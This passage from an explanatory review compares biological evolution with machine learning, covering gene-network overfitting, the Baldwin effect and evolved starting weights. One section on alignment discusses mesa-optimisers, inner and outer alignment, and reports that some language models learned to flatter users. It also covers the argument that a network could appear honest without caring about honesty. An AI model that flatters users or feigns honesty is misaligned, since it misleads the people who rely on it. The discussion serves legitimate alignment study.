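Evolution overfitted even at a good rate. With *K* at 20,000, the patterns that development produced became more like both the three targets and the whole class at first. Later they kept getting closer to the three targets but moved away from the class.

The overfitting comes from sampling only three targets. Within a body part, the useful states fix how the traits go together, so the correlation between any two of them is +1 or −1. Traits in different body parts are unrelated in the class as a whole, so their correlation there is zero. But three targets cannot split evenly into agreements and disagreements, so in the sample this correlation is at least 1/3 in size. Hebb's rule then links the traits because of this chance correlation.

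Machine learning has several methods of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting such accidents, and Kouvaris and colleagues tried biological counterparts of three of them. The first was noise, in the form of small random changes to the target in each generation. The other two were costs on links, with fitness defined as

fitness = ½(1 + *P* · *S* / *N*) − λ × cost

Here *N* is the number of traits, *P* · *S* measures how well the adult matches the target (with *P* rescaled to lie between −1 and 1), and λ sets how much the cost matters. The cost is the average squared link strength in L2 regularisation and the average absolute link strength in L1 regularisation.

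Noise made the unseen patterns somewhat more common, but it only postponed overfitting. The L2 penalty prevented further overfitting, although development still could not produce part of the class. With the L1 penalty, development matched the whole class perfectly. Finally, the researchers kept the links fixed and let only the starting levels evolve towards each of the eight patterns. The networks with the L1 penalty adapted fastest.

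Under an L2 penalty, trimming a link reduces the penalty less as the link gets weaker, so weak links tend to survive. Under L1, the reduction is the same however weak the link is, so links between body parts that bring little benefit disappear, while the useful links within each part remain. Generalisation was perfect at a penalty strength (λ) of 0.22, but at 0.4 the penalty was so strong that the networks learned nothing.

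Regulation does use a cell's resources, since the cell has to make the proteins involved. Selection can therefore favour sparse networks because they use fewer resources now, and better variation in future is a by-product. A small genome may restrain an artificial network in a similar way. But a penalty on complexity can also destroy evolvability. When Parter and colleagues stopped changing the goal and added a slight penalty for large circuits, the circuits lost their ability to adapt quickly to other goals within a few tens of generations. Such a penalty removes whatever current selection does not support. In a varied environment this includes accidental links, but in a constant one it also includes everything that was useful only in other environments.

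### Selection as Bayesian updating

Overfitting can also affect which genomes win, even if links cost nothing. Rappeport and Nitzan (2025), in *Fitness and Overfitness*, start from the equation that selection shares with Bayesian updating:

*x*′<sub>*i*</sub> = *x*<sub>*i*</sub> *f*<sub>*i*</sub> / Σ *x*<sub>*j*</sub> *f*<sub>*j*</sub>

For selection, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the share of type *i* and *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is its fitness. For Bayesian updating, *x*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of hypothesis *i* before the evidence, and *f*<sub>*i*</sub> is the probability of that evidence if the hypothesis is true. If two types are equally common and have fitnesses of 3 and 1, the first type's share rises to 75 per cent. Likewise, if two hypotheses are equally probable and the evidence has a probability of 0.9 under the first and 0.3 under the second, the first one's probability rises to 75 per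 cent. The founding population corresponds to the prior, the probabilities before any evidence. This is why the imaginary creatures of Ebtekar and colleagues could generalise only if simple functions were common from the start.

Bayesian learning automatically penalises needlessly complex hypotheses, and the equation implies that selection does too. In Rappeport and Nitzan's simulations, each genome is a function that turns environmental cues, such as temperature, into traits. A function's complexity is its number of adjustable coefficients, from one to nine in the main experiments. The population starts with 2,000 random functions of each complexity. Fitness depends on how close a function's response is to the ideal, plus random noise.

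In a typical generation, the fittest individual belonged to the most complex class. But the class that eventually took over usually had the same number of coefficients as the ideal function. A class's fitness can be written as

class fitness = fitness of its best member × (best member's share of the class before selection / its share after)

The fraction in brackets is called the Occam factor. It is small when the current winner was rare until now, which suggests that the winner is fitting chance conditions that may not last.

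For example, suppose a complex class has two equally common members. Their fitnesses are 1 and 0.2 in the first generation and 0.2 and 1 in the second. A simple class has one member, whose fitness is always 0.7. The complex class has the fittest individual in both generations, but its Occam factors are 0.6 and 0.33, so over the two generations it multiplies by 0.2, while the simple class multiplies by 0.49. If the two classes started out equally common, the simple one ends up as 71 per cent of the population. Rappeport and Nitzan call the complex class's disadvantage "overfitness".

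Part of this handicap comes from sampling, since 2,000 random functions cover nine dimensions more thinly than five. The winning class also matched the environment less exactly for small neural networks, though more complex environments still favoured more complex networks.

When the ideal function itself changed often, simpler classes outcompeted complex ones. A complex class contains some very fit members but has a lower average fitness at first, and selection needs time to make the best members common. If the ideal function changes before then, selection has to start again. In these simulations each new ideal function was unrelated to the last, so the population had no shared structure to learn, unlike the networks in *How evolution learns to generalise*.

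The simulations leave out mutation, recombination and frequency dependence. Rappeport and Nitzan therefore explain why selection might favour genomes that generalise, but not how a population produces phenotypes it has never had.

### How far do the models reach?

The gene-network models do produce new phenotypes, but researchers chose the environments. In the insect model, the body parts vary independently, and a penalty on links favours that independence. If some wings worked only with certain tails, a penalty high enough to remove the accidental links might remove useful ones too. In the student reimplementation, even moving one portrait sideways by two pixels made recall noisy and biased it strongly towards the other portrait.

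Kounios and colleagues answer part of this objection with a model that has no built-in modules. It has 100 genes, and fitness depends on how pairs of traits combine, which creates many local peaks. With a separate gene for each trait, evolution failed to find a best phenotype in 1,000 attempts. After regulatory links had evolved, it succeeded from all 1,000 random starting points. The links could help because all the peaks result from the same pairwise interactions, so ordinary peaks contain information about the rare high ones. But the landscape never changed, so the experiment shows generalisation to new phenotypes, not to new environments.

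Changing environments do not always have this effect. *The variability of evolvability* (2025) found that fitness landscapes differed greatly in whether and how evolvability evolved, and that the pattern of selection alone did not predict the outcome.

Selection may not be the only process that learns in this way. Watson and colleagues note that a network of springs that weaken under stress also comes to reflect the forces acting on it. *Evolution by natural induction* (2025) argues that gene networks and ecosystems could find adaptations through such changes without selection, and that selection might then only preserve them.

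### Evidence from living populations

The clearest experiment on living organisms is by Barnett and colleagues (2025). According to the review *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory*, they forced populations of the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* to switch repeatedly between two ecological states, and one lineage evolved a short repeated DNA sequence that mutates very easily and works as a reversible genetic switch. This is good evidence that selection can improve evolvability. But the bacteria had already evolved in both states, so the switch is a kind of memory of past conditions and may not help them adapt to a third state.

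Other experiments did use new conditions, but their results can be explained more simply, without learned structure. In *Prior evolution in stochastic versus constant temperatures affects RNA virus evolvability*, viruses that had evolved at randomly changing temperatures adapted better to a new extreme of 40°C than viruses that had evolved at a constant 37°C. The viruses from changing temperatures also had more genetic variation, which would help in many environments. The same review describes a yellow fluorescent protein that evolved a new colour faster after a period of strong selection. That selection had made the protein better at folding correctly, and so more tolerant of mutations in general.

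Wild species offer indirect evidence. Researchers can induce several species of *Pheidole* ants to produce large "supersoldiers" in the laboratory, although the ants' ancestors may have stopped producing them 45 to 60 million years ago. *Developmental bias as a cause and consequence of adaptive radiation and divergence* interprets this as a retained developmental programme. However, Szilágyi and colleagues suggest that old traits can return when a few connections reactivate in a network that selection maintains for its present uses, so such cases may not require a special memory.

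Researchers could test generalisation directly by repeating the design of the simulations with microbes. They would evolve the microbes under several combinations of conditions, such as different foods and temperatures, and hold one combination back. If the microbes had learned the structure these combinations share, they should adapt to the withheld combination faster than microbes from a constant environment, but have no such advantage under unrelated conditions. New mutants should also tend to suit the withheld combination before selection has acted on them, which would rule out existing genetic variation as the explanation.

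## Does the genome correspond to a network's weights or to its learning set-up?

The equations that connect selection with gradient descent treat a genome as a list of numbers, like the weights of a network. But a network's weights specify every connection in it, and the human genome is far too small to do the same for a brain. Researchers disagree about what a genome corresponds to in machine learning, and the answer affects what we can infer from human evolution about trained AI systems.

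### How much wiring fits into a genome?

Zador compares the size of the genome with the size of the brain. DNA is a string of nucleotides, which come in four kinds, so each nucleotide carries at most two bits. The human genome has about 3 × 10^9 nucleotides and can hold about 6 × 10^9 bits, or 750 megabytes, which Zador rounds up to a gigabyte. The brain has about 10^11 neurons with more than 1,000 synapses (connections) each. To record where one synapse leads, a list must single out one neuron in 10^11, which takes about 37 bits. Listing 10^14 synapses would therefore take

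10^14 × 37 = 3.7 × 10^15 bits

This is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, and it leaves out the strengths of the synapses.

A genome can hold a full list of the connections in a small nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so the list would take fewer than 60,000 bits, and worms of the same inbred strain have largely the same wiring. A mammal's genome is too small for such a list, so it must contain rules for growing a brain. These rules can be very short. For example, the single rule "connect every neuron to its four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Another short rule is to look for whichever network plays the board game Go best, but it leaves nearly all the work of finding that network to a later search. A genome can combine rules that build particular circuits with rules that let the animal learn the rest.

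Although the calculation rules out a complete list of connections in the genome, animals could still be born knowing a lot. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows that differ greatly in length and complexity, and mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig like their biological parents. Innate structure and learning often work together. Rats have place cells, neurons that become active when the animal is in a particular place. Young rats form a map of such cells the first time they explore outside the nest, so the tendency to make maps is innate, but the content of each map depends on where the rat has been.

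The marbled lungfish has more than 40 times as much DNA as a human, though even its genome would be about 15,000 times too small to list the connections of a human brain. Zador takes the existence of such large genomes as a hint that a small genome may be an advantage, because rules that must serve many circuits are likely to be general. Engineers have since tested this idea by compressing networks into small artificial genomes.

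### Weights, set-up or both?

Some researchers still match the genome to the weights. Buckman argues in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution* that training a network corresponds to evolution, and regards backpropagation as a vastly more efficient way to calculate the change that selection produces on average. On this view, an animal's learning corresponds to in-context learning, in which a trained language model picks up a pattern from its input text while its weights stay the same. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei* (2026). A model that reads a list of houses with their sizes and prices can continue the pattern, which amounts to fitting a line.

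The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues for a different match in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities.) He matches the genome to the code an engineer writes to train a program, a lifetime of learning to the training run, and the way an adult thinks and acts to the trained program. Natural selection then corresponds to the engineers' work of writing the code, which they finish before the training run begins. *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (CuriousApe11, 2023) lists what selection shapes on this view: the brain's architecture, its initial state and the rule by which experience changes it. Byrnes adds the reward function, which determines which outcomes the brain treats as good.

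Zador thinks that ordinary training of a neural network corresponds to both evolution and learning in animals. Most of the data that shaped an animal's behaviour came from the lives of its ancestors, and the animal inherits the result. A network that starts from random weights has no such inheritance, so it must get everything from its training data. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name as "supervised learning" for training on labelled examples.

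Several people who have built language models compare pretraining at least partly to evolution. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI in its early years, calls it "crappy evolution" in Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy* (2025), because it is a practical way to reach a starting point with a lot of built-in knowledge. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (2025), Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, says that pretraining "tries to play the role of both" evolution and a person's early years. Amodei places it somewhere between the two. He points out that a language model starts with random weights, while a human brain starts with regions that already connect to particular inputs and outputs.

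Patel objects to Karpathy that evolution supplies an algorithm for finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself. Karpathy largely agrees but replies that pretraining supplies both. A model absorbs facts from the internet and also develops internal procedures, such as those behind in-context learning. Karpathy would like to remove much of the knowledge and keep the procedures, because models seem to rely too heavily on what they remember. Models can also store more information than a genome can. The largest model Patel mentions, a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion weights, takes up about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, nearly 200 times the capacity of the human genome.

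Sutskever compares old skills with new ones to try to isolate what evolution supplied. Our ancestors needed vision, hearing and movement for many millions of years, so evolution may have given us strong built-in assumptions for these. Mathematics and programming are too recent for that. If people still learn them quickly and reliably, Sutskever argues, they probably have a better general method of learning than today's models. But people inherit that method through the genome too, so the comparison separates assumptions about particular subjects from a good way to learn any subject, and both are part of the learning set-up.

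### What changes, what guides it and what carries over

We can judge which comparison fits better by looking at what each process changes, what feedback guides the change and what carries over to the next round.

| Process | What changes | Feedback | What carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The mix of genomes, and brains only through development | Numbers of offspring, generation by generation | The genome |
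| Learning in a lifetime | The synapses of one brain | Rewards and prediction errors, many times a minute | The whole brain until death, then only what others have learned from it |
| Gradient descent | Every weight of one network | A slope for every weight, at every step | All the weights |
| In-context learning | The network's temporary activity | The text so far | Nothing, once the text is gone |

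Gradient descent is closer to learning in a lifetime than to natural selection in three respects. It acts directly on connections, gets frequent feedback and continues from the connections it has just changed, whereas selection starts every generation with new brains. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, 2025) stresses the difference in feedback, saying that selection could give our ancestors only a handful of bits per generation. This may be too low for a sexual population, but even the limit of 600 bits that Hledík and colleagues calculated for humans is far less than the feedback gradient descent gets, which includes a slope for each of billions of weights.

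Byrnes's comparison therefore describes the mechanism best, and it is compatible with Zador's, which describes what the mechanism has to accomplish. Pretraining changes weights much as learning changes synapses, but it also has to make up for starting without any evolved structure. To match a genome, however, the code in Byrnes's comparison would also have to generate a useful starting network instead of random weights.

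In software, a genome can be a complete list of a network's weights and still act as a learning set-up. Midler and Vazquez (2026), in *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, briefly trained each network in a population by gradient descent and then scored it. They made offspring by mutating the weights that the best networks had before this training, so nothing a parent had learned passed to its offspring. One task was to balance a pole for up to 1,000 time steps. Without further training, a network evolved this way lasted about five steps, no longer than an untrained one.

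The other task was to learn which attributes belong to which plants and animals. Here too, performance before training did not improve over 4,000 generations, but learning became much faster. Gradient descent needed 148 passes through the data to reach the target, compared with 1,597 from an ordinary random start. The editors of the journal eLife called the evidence "incomplete". The networks learned the same task they had evolved on, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have learned a new one faster.

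### The gap between the two loops

In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope (2023) estimates that learning makes about 1.2 billion updates for every one that selection makes, assuming that a brain changes its connections twice a second and a generation lasts 20 years. Most of what an animal learns is lost when it dies. The sharp left turn is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many fields while the methods for keeping it safe stop working. Some people expect it because human abilities grew so quickly compared with the pace of evolution.

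Pope attributes that growth to culture, which let people pass on part of what they had learned. Even if only one ten-thousandth of that learning reached the next generation, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times faster than genes do. AI developers have no similar gain available, because they already spend most of their computation on the learner itself. Pope mentions a two-level training method whose inner loop used 10 to 40 times as much computation as its outer loop, far less than a billion times. Later researchers got about the same performance from the method with almost no inner loop.

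Pope's figures are rough, since nobody knows how to count a brain's updates or how much information each contains. *We don’t understand what happened with culture enough* objects that the account of evolutionary history behind them is misleading. Some of what animals learn outlives them. Many songbirds, for example, learn their songs from older birds. This makes the difference between humans and other species less sharp, but AI training still has no loop that throws away nearly everything it learns.

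### From human goals to AI goals

The choice of comparison also matters in a dispute about alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what their designers intend. Selection favoured people who left more offspring, yet few people aim to do that, and many use contraception. Some researchers take this as a warning that trained AI systems will also have aims that differ from what training rewarded.

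Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, make the warning precise. They call the training process the base optimiser. If it produces a network that itself searches for actions that score well by some internal standard, that network is a mesa-optimiser, from a Greek word for "below". The internal standard may agree with the training score during training but differ from it elsewhere. For example, if an agent learns to find doors in mazes where every door is red, it may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and we can tell which only by testing it in a maze with blue doors. In their comparison, evolution is the base optimiser, human brains are mesa-optimisers and contraception corresponds to the blue doors.

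Yudkowsky and Soares, whose 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, explain in *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* how such a mismatch can arise. A squirrel could in principle store nuts as part of a plan to survive the winter and breed, but only with a brain that understands winter and breeding. Squirrels had to survive without one, and selection could find an urge to hide nuts much more easily. Human taste has a similar origin. Sweetness was a good sign of nutritious food for our ancestors, but now the tastiest foods are often unhealthy. Yudkowsky and Soares think that gradient descent also tends to find whatever is easiest and works at the time.

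The argument has five steps:

1. Selection favoured genomes whose carriers left more offspring.
2. People mostly pursue other things, even when these leave them with fewer offspring.
3. A process that selects for one result can therefore produce a system that pursues another.
4. Gradient descent resembles natural selection in whatever caused this.
5. A trained AI system will therefore probably pursue something other than what its training rewarded.

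The first three steps don't depend on what the genome corresponds to, but the fourth does, and so does the word "probably" in the fifth. Hubinger and colleagues claim little more than the first three. They call their comparison "an evocative analogy" that is, to some extent, also an existence proof. Byrnes accepts this use of the comparison, agreeing in a reply to CuriousApe11 that a system trained with some reward need not want that reward, or even know what it is, and calling evolution a perfectly good example.

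Pope disputes the fourth step. Each life is a new training run, in which a new brain learns from its own surroundings, so a person who grows up today is not a mind that evolution trained on the savannah and then moved to a city. The difference between ancestral and modern behaviour therefore shows what happens when the same set-up learns from different data, not how one trained network behaves when its inputs change and its weights stay fixed, as in the maze with blue doors.

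Trainers can also correct faults that selection could not. According to a summary of Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, selection could not act against a taste for ice cream because our ancestors had no ice cream, whereas researchers can penalise an AI system for unwanted behaviour. This works only for faults that trainers recognise. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that companies often rewarded language models for pleasing users, and that some models learned to flatter people, even people who were losing touch with reality. Users had approved of answers that only seemed helpful as well as answers that were. This example supports the warning without relying on an analogy with evolution.

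Another difference is that selection shaped human motives before any brain could understand reproduction, whereas human values appear throughout language models' training data. Pope thinks this should make those values easier to instil. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that understanding a motive is different from having it. A system can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk, and it can imitate friendliness without being friendly. Their reply shows that understanding a value isn't sufficient for having it, but Pope needs only the weaker claim that understanding helps, and the example of drunk people is no evidence against that.

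If the genome corresponds to the learning set-up, the human example contains two mismatches. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish outer alignment, in which the training score matches what the designers want, from inner alignment, in which the trained system's aim matches the score. If evolution is the training process and fitness is the score, people's use of contraception is a failure of inner alignment. In Byrnes's comparison, the brain's own reward system, which responds to things like sweetness, supplies the training score. The gap between sweetness and fitness is then a failure of outer alignment, like a poorly written reward function. Inner alignment concerns whether adults want what their reward systems reinforce, and someone who refuses dessert for the sake of health does not entirely want that.

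On this view, human history is partly a warning about badly chosen rewards, and evidence about inner alignment should come from how people acquire values as they grow up. Byrnes still expects very difficult inner alignment problems, whether engineers design the learning algorithm or an automated search finds it.

Human goals also include some apparent successes. Sutskever notes that nearly everyone cares about their standing with other people, including people with many kinds of mental illness. A gene could plausibly help link the smell of food to the brain's reward system, but social standing is a concept the brain has to work out from many clues. The genome doesn't seem to assign reward to a fixed location in the brain, a possibility Sutskever considered, because children who lose half of their brain still develop the usual regions in the other half. It is unclear how the set-up reliably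 produces the desire. Patel wonders whether such old emotions, which still guide people in a changed world, count as an example of successful alignment. But nobody designed them, and it is easy to find successes in hindsight by looking only at the desires that survived.

Pope goes further, concluding that once we know why something happened in evolution and know that the cause is absent from AI training, we should leave evolution out of the discussion, even as an illustration. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* answers that this standard would rule out almost every argument from comparable cases. Pope is right that a case loses most of its predictive value when its cause is absent, but the existence proof in the third step remains. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* proposes a comparison that retains more of the argument. Breeders, like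 trainers, choose which traits to favour and can change their minds when the results disappoint them. Both may also favour a trait for how it looks and get something else along with it.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that selection edits a small genome while gradient descent edits every weight, but they think this difference is a further reason to worry about AI. They suggest that a genome is too small to hold a complete guide to when lying is useful, so selection sometimes produced a simpler solution, which was people who really care about honesty. A network has room for a huge number of separate patterns of conversation and could learn to appear honest without caring about honesty. Their explanation of human honesty is speculative, and they acknowledge that biologists have no complete theory of how such traits evolved. Most species that evolved through equally small genomes did not become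 friendly, and lions, for instance, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

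## How does learning within a lifetime change what evolution finds?

If a genome produces an organism that can learn, the genome's fitness depends on what the organism learns. Learning can therefore change which genomes spread, even though nothing an organism learns enters its genes. The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed such a process in 1896, and biologists now call it the Baldwin effect.

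Turney (1996), in *How to Shift Bias*, divides the effect of learning on evolution into two parts. First, learning can complete a partial instinct. If a behaviour is useful only when complete, an animal born with half of it benefits only if it can learn the rest. Selection can then favour the partial instinct. Second, learning takes time and energy and involves mistakes, so in a stable environment selection favours animals that have less to learn. Over many generations, an instinct may replace a behaviour that once had to be learned.

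The outcome of the Baldwin effect resembles that of Lamarckian inheritance, in which parents pass on traits they acquired during their lives, but the mechanism is different. Suppose a bird learns to crack a new kind of nut. Under Lamarckian inheritance, its chicks would hatch already knowing how. Under the Baldwin effect, they inherit only the genes that allowed their parent to learn. A chick with a helpful mutation may learn sooner and leave more offspring, and the mutation then spreads.

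Hinton and Nowlan (1987) point out in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* that Lamarckian inheritance would also face a computational problem. To store a learned skill in the genome, an organism would have to work out which genetic changes would produce that skill after development and learning, which is usually very hard. Engineers avoid this problem when an artificial genome lists a network's weights, because they can copy the trained weights back into it.

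### A needle in a haystack

Hinton and Nowlan built the first computer model of the Baldwin effect. Each organism has a small neural network with 20 possible connections. Only one of the 2^20 (about a million) ways of setting them is useful, so a network with 19 correct connections is no better than one with none.

One gene controls each connection and has three variants. Variant 1 fixes the connection correctly, variant 0 fixes it wrongly, and variant ? leaves it to learning. To learn, the organism sets all its ? connections at random and tries again until it finds the good network or has made 1,000 guesses. Turney gives the fitness of an organism that succeeds after *i* guesses as

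fitness = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − *i*) / 1,000

An organism born with the good network has a fitness of 20, and one that never finds it has a fitness of 1. Each guess lowers fitness by 0.019.

The population has 1,000 members. At the start, each gene is ? with a probability of one half, and 1 or 0 with a probability of one quarter each. Fitter organisms are more likely to become parents, and each offspring combines genes from two parents. Parents pass on a ? gene as a ?, whatever they learned.

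A single 0, meaning a gene fixed at the wrong value, makes success impossible. The chance of having none is 0.75^20, or about 0.003, so about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no 0s. These typically have 13 connections left to learn, which allows 8,192 combinations. Some have fewer, and on average such an organism has about an 18 per cent chance of finding the good network within 1,000 guesses. An organism is therefore likely to succeed within a few generations, and it will leave far more offspring than the others.

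From there, selection has a slope to climb. For organisms with no wrong genes, the formula gives these average fitnesses:

| Connections left to learning | Average fitness |
|---|---|
| 13 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 7.9 |
| 5 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 19.96 |
| 0 | 20 |

After 50 generations the 0s had almost disappeared, and the remaining genes were about 55 per cent 1s and 45 per cent ?s. An organism with that mixture has an average fitness of about 11.6. Without learning, 50 generations would test only 50,000 of a million possible genomes, and Hinton and Nowlan's simulations without learning never found the good network.

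The table also shows why so many ?s remained. Replacing the last ? with a 1 raises fitness by only 0.2 per cent, which is too little to overcome drift reliably in a population of 1,000. Turney describes a longer run by Inman Harvey, in which the number of ?s kept falling for 500 generations but never reached zero. The model therefore shows the first part of the Baldwin effect much more clearly than the second.

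Turney compares a genome full of ?s to a learner with a weak inductive bias, and a genome full of 1s to one with a strong bias. A strong bias speeds up learning if it is correct and does harm if it is wrong. Turney therefore suggests that algorithms that adjust their own biases should start with weak ones and strengthen them gradually, as this population did.

### Did the population need to learn?

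*Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution* (Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari, 2014) shows that the good genome can spread through a sexual population without learning once it has been found. Hinton and Nowlan had argued that mating would break it up. In the model, an offspring takes its genes from one parent up to a random point and from the other parent after it. If one parent has the good genome and the other is random, about one offspring in 19 has the good genome. With a fitness of 20, the good genome takes part in about 40 matings per generation in a large population, so it leaves about two good copies and spreads quickly.

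Santos and colleagues then ran the model without learning, starting with equal numbers of 0s and 1s. The good genome took over in about 17 per cent of runs, after 174 generations on average. In the other runs, drift eliminated at least one of the correct variants first. The model has no mutation, so a lost variant cannot return.

Fontanari and Santos (2017), in *The revival of the Baldwin Effect*, used the original mixture of 1s, 0s and ?s and ran each simulation until the whole population was genetically identical. With learning, the population evolved all 20 correct genes in 16.7 per cent of runs. Without learning, the chance of this was about one in ten million. They conclude that learning improves the odds by about six orders of magnitude.

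But this comparison handicaps the non-learners, because they still carry the ?s, which are useless to them, so only a quarter of their genes are correct at the start. When half of their genes are correct at the start, non-learners succeed about as often as learners do, and they take 174 generations instead of about 2,000. The advantage of learning in this model is that it raises fitness early. Learners can still learn the last few connections if their population never acquires the correct genes for them, but a non-learning population that loses the correct variant of even one gene stays at a fitness of 1.

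Learning also lets a population test many more networks. A thousand organisms with 1,000 guesses each can make a million guesses per generation, about as many as there are possible networks. Santos and colleagues estimate that 100,000 organisms that don't learn would do about as well, so adding one organism helps about as much as adding ten guesses. Learning is then worthwhile if a guess takes less than a tenth of the resources needed to produce a new organism, which is plausible for animals.

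It is also plausible for robots, since building a new body takes much more effort than trying a new controller. In *The Effects of Learning in Morphologically Evolving Robot Systems*, robots that learned took eight generations to reach the speed that the others reached in 21. The learning robots used more tests, but they were still much faster when both groups had the same number of tests.

Too much learning can hinder evolution, however. In Fontanari and Santos's simulations, a fully innate solution was most likely to evolve when organisms had about 250 guesses, rather than 1,000. When learning is easy, organisms with different genomes end up almost equally fit, so selection between them is weak. Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues report a similar finding from Keesing and Stork's *Evolution and Learning in Neural Networks*, in which networks evolved starting weights for recognising digits.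 Too much or too little learning slowed evolution. Varying the number of training steps at random helped, because at any time some networks had to manage with little training.

*How intelligence can change the course of evolution* (2017) finds that learning can change which genome wins in an environment that changes in cycles. The outcome depends on how fast organisms learn compared with how often conditions change.

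Evidence from nature is weaker than evidence from simulations. Santos and colleagues discuss dark-eyed juncos, birds that settled in coastal California, where a flexible breeding season seems to have helped them establish a population. This may be an example of the first part of the effect, but the study didn't show that genetic changes later replaced the flexible response.

### How a slow loop can supervise a fast one

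Hinton and Nowlan assume that an organism recognises the good network when it finds it. Real animals rarely have such a reliable signal. They can't measure how many offspring they will have, so they learn from substitutes such as taste and pain, which can be misleading.

*Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning*, an essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern, uses a business analogy to explain how evolution can keep such substitutes useful. If a business's only feedback were whether it went bankrupt, it would get one bit of information about perhaps billions of decisions, and would not learn which were mistakes. Sales figures arrive more often and are easier to link to particular decisions, but a manager who pursues sales alone may sell everything at a loss. Bankruptcy eventually removes companies that follow the wrong measure.

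Within a lifetime, the fast inner loop learns from frequent but imperfect feedback, while the slow outer loop of evolution compares complete learners by their actual success. The outer loop doesn't need to identify which decision caused a failure, because it can replace the whole learner, including the measure the learner was following.

Gwern's main example from machine learning is a DeepMind system from 2018 that played capture the flag, a team game in which players steal the opposing team's flag. Each of its 30 agents learned within games by reinforcement learning, from points for events such as capturing a flag. An agent could collect many points and still make its team lose, so the outer loop selected agents by whether they won matches. It replaced weaker agents with copies of stronger ones, altering how many points each event gave and how the copies learned.

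This arrangement works only if the outer signal measures real success and the system can copy its successful learners accurately. Gwern argues that companies fail the second condition, because a new division may lack whatever made its parent company successful. The outer loop must also keep up with changes in the environment. Evolution, for example, has not yet adjusted the human taste for sweetness to our current environment.

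Gwern sees pain as a way to bring some of this supervision into a single lifetime. Such a signal gives little protection if the learner can ignore or disable it. Researchers once gave people who could not feel pain gloves and socks that warned them of dangerous heat or pressure, but the patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. When the researchers added electric shocks, some patients turned the shocks off, did the dangerous thing, and turned them back on.

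### Evolving starting weights and bodies

*Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (Fernando, Sygnowski and colleagues, 2018) tested the effect with larger neural networks. In the first task, each lifetime used a different sine wave, with a random height and horizontal shift. A network trained on ten points from the curve for five steps of gradient descent, then had to predict ten other points. Its offspring inherited mutated copies of its starting weights, without the changes from training.

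No fixed curve could match every wave, so the network could not solve the task without learning. Evolution instead found a useful starting point. Before any training, the evolved network produced a sine wave, which five training steps could adjust to fit a new one. The results were about as good as those of MAML, a meta-learning method that uses gradients to find starting weights by calculating how changing them would alter the loss after training. Fernando and colleagues found MAML more data-efficient in simple cases, but evolution can also adjust settings that have no gradient.

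They then compared Baldwinian with Lamarckian inheritance, using a simulated cheetah. When the cheetah had to run at a target speed that rose slightly in each episode, Lamarckian inheritance worked better, because the weights learned for one speed were a good starting point for the next. When the required direction alternated between forwards and backwards, the Lamarckian cheetahs learned only to run backwards, while the Baldwinian ones learned to run in both directions. Evolution also raised the learning rate under Baldwinian inheritance and lowered it under Lamarckian inheritance.

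Fernando and colleagues conclude that Baldwinian inheritance suits varied or quickly changing tasks, and Lamarckian inheritance suits narrow ones. This is plausible, but the direction task had only two runs of each kind. The Lamarckian cheetahs also kept their trained weights from one episode to the next, while the Baldwinian ones returned to their starting weights. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of inheriting learned weights from that of carrying them between tasks within a lifetime.

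*Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution* (Gupta, Savarese and colleagues, 2021) evolved bodies instead of neural network weights. Each genome described a simulated animal's limbs and joints. A neural network learned to control each body from scratch over 5 million steps, and its final reward determined the body's fitness. Bodies competed in groups of four, and the winner of each group produced a mutated offspring. A typical run tested about 4,000 bodies over about ten generations.

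Later generations needed less practice than their ancestors to reach the same level of performance, although selection rewarded only the final result. Their bodies had become more stable and used less energy, which probably made them easier to control. Every controller still started from scratch, so no behaviour became innate.

Gupta and colleagues also tested the best bodies on eight new tasks, with newly trained controllers. Bodies that had evolved to push a box over rough ground did better than bodies that had evolved on flat ground on seven of the eight. Their advantage was larger when the controllers had a fifth of the training. This is good evidence of a useful inductive bias, because the bodies had not been selected for these tasks.

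Robots can gain more from learning in later generations for reasons other than the evolution of their bodies. *Enhancing robot evolution through Lamarckian principles* measures how much robots improve through learning in a system that copies learned weights back into the genome. This improvement grew over the generations. It also grew, though more slowly, in a control experiment that gave every offspring a random new body, so evolved bodies can explain only part of the increase.

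### Evolving a network to learn faster

Midler and Vazquez's experiment from the previous section needs a similar control. In their task with plants and animals, each generation had 100 networks, and every network trained for 100 epochs, or passes through the data, before being scored. Only the three best networks could be copied, and a network's chance of being copied depended on its lead over the third, so nearly all offspring came from the top two. Each child received its parent's weights from before training, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 on every weight.

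Training time fell from 1,597 epochs to 148, which Midler and Vazquez interpret as evolution creating an inductive bias that speeds up learning. They present the method as new, saying that earlier models, including Hinton and Nowlan's, passed learned weights to offspring. But offspring in Hinton and Nowlan's model inherited only the original genes, and Fernando and colleagues had already evolved starting weights without passing on what the networks learned.

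The search was expensive compared with what it saved:

100 networks × 100 epochs × 4,000 generations = 40 million network-epochs

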